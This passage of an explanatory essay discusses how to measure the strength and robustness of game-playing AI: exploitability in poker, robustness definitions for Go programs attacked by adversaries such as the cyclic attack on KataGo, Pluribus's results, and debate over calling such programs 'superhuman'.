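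Timbers and colleagues compare chess with poker to argue that exploitability is an incomplete measure of an agent's strength. Developers could improve a deterministic chess program from beginner to champion without changing its exploitability. But in poker, the cards are random and most errors cost money only in some hands, so exploitability falls gradually as a program improves. Exploitability could therefore track the progress from Polaris to Cepheus.

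Chess and Go programs that choose some moves at random can also have intermediate exploitability. If a program makes the expected reply with probability 0.9 at each of 20 moves, a memorised winning line works only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the time. But a best response handles the unexpected replies too, so the program's exploitability may still be close to 1.

### Measuring the cost of an exploit

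Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it can beat an agent. In the 2020 version of their paper, they tried this with agents trained by the AlphaZero method. In Go, the exploiter learned to beat the agent at every search setting they tested, but took much longer when the agent searched more. In chess, it beat a version of the agent trained for 50,000 steps but not versions trained for 100,000 or more.

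The exploiter's failure doesn't prove that the later chess versions were hard to exploit. Even the fully trained agent could beat the chess engine Stockfish only up to level 5. Timbers and colleagues think their exploiter, which started with a random network, had nothing to learn from because it never won a game. The amount of training therefore depends on the exploiter's learning method as well as on the agent.

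Tseng and colleagues propose a formal version of this measure for Go programs, called training-compute robustness. At level p, it is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against the program while using no more computation per move than the program does. A program that always resigns has practically no robustness by this measure, because any opponent beats it without training. A champion with one obscure losing line could be very robust, because an adversary might need a lot of training to find that line.

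Experiments can only put an upper limit on this robustness, since someone may always find a way to train an adversary with less compute. The original cyclic adversary won 97% of its games after training with about 10% of KataGo's compute, so KataGo's robustness at p = 0.03 is at most about 10% of its own training compute. The result also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who has a program's weights can copy it and win half of the games without any training, so every program has zero robustness at p = 0.5 against such an attacker.

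Measuring robustness by the compute needed to train an adversary shows how hard it is to find an exploit, but not how hard it is to use one. The cyclic adversary took more than 2,000 GPU-days to train, but Pelrine then learned the attack by studying the adversary's games.

#### Mistakes that a person would avoid

Tseng and colleagues also define human robustness, which compares a program's mistakes with what a person would do in its place. A program is human-robust if an observer who knows everything about the game could never get a consistently and substantially better result by handing some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The person must choose the better moves on purpose and without hindsight.

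The words "on purpose" exclude lucky habits. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already lost, which wastes moves but could protect them from the cyclic attack. They stop doing this as they improve, so Tseng and colleagues don't count it as real robustness.

The definition also has to specify which opponents the program might face. Otherwise, one of them could be a far stronger player that resigns whenever it detects a human move. A person could then always improve on the program's result, so no program could be human-robust.

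All the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested fail even the weakest version of this standard. An amateur could take over from the program in time to capture the small group inside the ring in the cyclic attacks, and would not give away the two stones in the gift attack.

#### Mistakes that more search can correct

Tseng and colleagues' third definition, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program gets more computation per move. They compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. If it improves much more slowly against the adversary, extra search does little to correct the weakness. None of the defended programs had strong robustness of this kind against the most effective adversaries.

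An agent can be robust to an attack under one definition but not under another. KataGo usually avoids the gift attack when it searches enough, so it is fairly robust by the inference-compute definition. It does worse by the definitions based on training compute and human play, because the attack took little compute to train and an amateur would have avoided the mistake.

### Human champions have weaknesses too

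Nobody has measured the exploitability of a human champion. KataGo's attackers could play many thousands of games against a frozen copy of the program, which did not learn from them. Testing a human in the same way would require a champion who forgot each game immediately. It may therefore be unfair to compare KataGo's worst case with the ordinary match results of humans.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from February 2023, prompted a discussion of this objection. One commenter imagined someone who queries a simulation of the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen millions of times and finds a way to beat him. The commenter considered it borderline whether this would really count as beating Carlsen.

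The post's author replied that chess players already prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Nobody can memorise a complete tree of winning moves, so a player has to understand the idea behind an exploit and apply it to new positions. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit.

Whether or not the test was fair to KataGo, its results are relevant to how the program performs in practice, because users can face opponents who prepared the same way. Anyone can download KataGo's networks and practise against a copy that never learns from its losses, and people have carried out the cyclic attack by hand.

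The worst case matters less if a program's strategy stays secret. Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, argues that developers of such a program may not need to worry about opponents who exploit it as much as possible. Opponents would have to learn the strategy from play, and even with a copy of it, they would probably lack the resources to compute a best response during a match in a large game.

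Secrecy is only partial protection, however. Brown and Sandholm did not release the code of their later poker program, Pluribus, because people play poker for money. But they also note that humans learned to beat Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents with experience.

### Low exploitability does not bring high winnings

As the earlier Leduc poker match showed, a strategy that is almost impossible to exploit may win little from weak opponents. Timbers and colleagues' near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what a best response could have. In Liar's Dice, a strategy from the same algorithm won 87% of the possible amount. An equilibrium strategy wins more when the opponent's mistakes lose to sound play in general than when they lose only to a player who targets them.

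A player has to accept some risk to target an opponent's mistakes. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Strategy | Average payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each sign one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 43.3%, Rock 33.3%, Scissors 23.3% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Always Paper | 0.25 | 1 |

No strategy with an exploitability of 0.1 or less wins more than 0.05 per game from this opponent. In poker, Restricted Nash Response finds compromises of this kind. As Davis explains, it trains a strategy against an opponent that follows a fixed model with probability p and otherwise learns by CFR. The result is an equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. That best response can do badly if the real opponent differs even slightly from the model. For values of p in between, no strategy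 with equal or lower exploitability wins more from the model than the result does.

#### Opponents with limited power to exploit

Davis's main objection is that exploitability doesn't measure how easily an opponent can reach the worst case. In limit hold'em, a program that always raises is almost five times as exploitable as one that always folds. But an opponent has to play each hand in a particular way to win the maximum from the program that always raises, while any opponent who doesn't immediately fold wins the maximum from the one that always folds.

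Exploitability can be a poor predictor of match results. Davis cites an experiment in which Waugh compared Leduc poker strategies that came from different simplified versions of the game. The correlation between exploitability and tournament ranking was only 0.15 when total winnings decided the ranking, and 0.30 when the weakest strategy dropped out each round.

Davis therefore proposes testing strategies against "pretty-good responses", which exploit an opponent but with limited power. Let f(B) be the strategy that a responder chooses against B. The responder is pretty good if

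u(f(B), B) ≥ u(f(C), B)

for all strategies B and C. In other words, when the responder faces B, it never does better by acting as if it faced C. This is equivalent to always picking the best answer from a fixed set of strategies, and different sets give different measures.

| Strategies available to the responder | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| One fixed strategy | The result against one opponent |
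| All entrants in a tournament | The worst result in that tournament |
| All equilibrium strategies | The largest loss to an equilibrium player |
| All strategies that use certain groups of hands | The largest loss to opponents who use the same groups |
| All strategies in the game | Exploitability |

In Waugh's experiment, the largest loss to an equilibrium player was a much better predictor than exploitability, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. This may be partly because the competing strategies themselves approximated equilibrium play. Calculating this loss is also impractical in large games, since it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium.

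Davis used pretty-good responses to compare a CFR strategy with a CFR-BR strategy, which trains against best responses to reduce its exploitability. The opponents also grouped hands, some very coarsely and others in great detail. The CFR-BR strategy lost much less than the CFR strategy to the most detailed opponent, a true best response. But it lost more to simpler opponents, including one whose simplified game was about twice as large as the one used to train the two strategies. Fairly weak opponents won almost as much from the CFR-BR strategy as a best response did, while only very detailed opponents came close to doing so against the CFR strategy.

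The CFR strategy would therefore suit a match against opponents with limited computing power, while the CFR-BR strategy would be safer if attackers could study it with large computers.

Developers can also train a strategy to do well against a particular kind of opponent. Davis proves that if counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) trains against a pretty-good response, its average strategy converges to one that does as well as possible against that response. In Leduc poker, strategies trained against an opponent that learned through tree search did better against such opponents than an equilibrium strategy did. But these strategies lack the equilibrium's guarantee against all other opponents.

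Developers who don't know which opponents their agent will meet can report several measures. For large games, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new exploiter at each stage of an agent's training and also reports the results of 1,024 games between the final agent and each rival.

### Games with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy's guarantee depends on one player's loss being the other's gain. With three players, the guarantee fails because two of them can change their strategies together at the third player's expense.

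Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If everyone chooses heads, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players switch to tails, the one who still chooses heads loses 2 every time. Tossing a coin would reduce the average loss to 1.

In games with more than two players, researchers can still calculate how much each player would gain by changing strategy alone. But even if that gain is zero for everyone, it doesn't measure how much a player could lose when several others change their strategies. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, likewise warns that a player can follow an exact equilibrium strategy and still lose.

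Players can fail to reach an equilibrium even when all of them are trying to play one. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand game, where each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player calculates one independently, their points will probably not be evenly spaced. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

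#### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm therefore developed Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, to consistently beat elite professionals rather than to reach an equilibrium. Like Libratus, Pluribus combined a blueprint with search during each hand. It learned the blueprint with a form of CFR, which is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in this game.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each against five professionals from a group of 13. After a correction for luck, it won 48 mbb/h, with a standard error of 25. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97, so these hands alone are only moderately strong evidence that Pluribus was better. In another test, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time. Two professionals played 5,000 hands each, and Pluribus won an average of 32 mbb/h from them, with a standard error of 15.

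Neither test measured how much Pluribus could lose to a trained exploiter or to several opponents who worked together.

*Beyond Reasoning* reports that the liar's-poker agent Solly won 0.17 units per hand against two elite humans in the three-player game. The standard error was 0.15, so the players may have been equally strong. In the exploiter test, each attacker played against two frozen copies of Solly, so the 0.25 units per round that the attackers won measure how much one attacker can gain from two Sollys. The test did not measure how much a single Solly can lose to two attackers.

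Equilibrium methods may still be useful in such games. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes that programs based on CFR did well in three-player limit hold'em competitions. Yet CFR did not converge to an equilibrium even in three-player Leduc poker, so according to the paper it is unclear what to conclude from this success.

### What should "superhuman" mean?

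In Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019), Brown called Pluribus's winnings "a superhuman performance", referring to its average results against professionals. By this standard, KataGo is also superhuman, even though a person who knows the cyclic attack can beat it.

The attacks on KataGo led some researchers to qualify the word "superhuman". In the 2024 Scientific American article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who co-wrote both studies of attacks on KataGo, says his team has started to use "typically superhuman".

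*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further and declines to call any Go program superhuman, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. It argues that strength should be judged by the match score, wherever the winner's knowledge came from. One commenter found the title misleading, since a computer had discovered the strategy those players used after a large amount of training.

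The same commenter at first suspected that the weakness was specific to KataGo. A member of the team behind the attack replied that the adversary also won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. A player who won that often against the best human would rank among the world's top 250. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

Commenters also objected to the post calling games "solved" when programs play them at a superhuman level. KataGo never solved Go in the sense that Cepheus nearly solved limit hold'em, so its losses could not make Go "unsolved" again.

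Wu and the post's author agree that KataGo beats professionals in ordinary games and that people can exploit it. They disagree mainly about which fact should decide whether it is superhuman. Wu's phrase describes both facts, but "on average" and "typically" still depend on who the opponents are. If most of KataGo's opponents learned the cyclic attack, an unpatched version might no longer be superhuman on average.

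The post's stricter meaning of "strong" is hard to apply because match results can't establish that no human will ever find a winning strategy. KataGo would have seemed to meet even this standard until researchers reported the cyclic attack, although it already had the weakness that the attack exploits.
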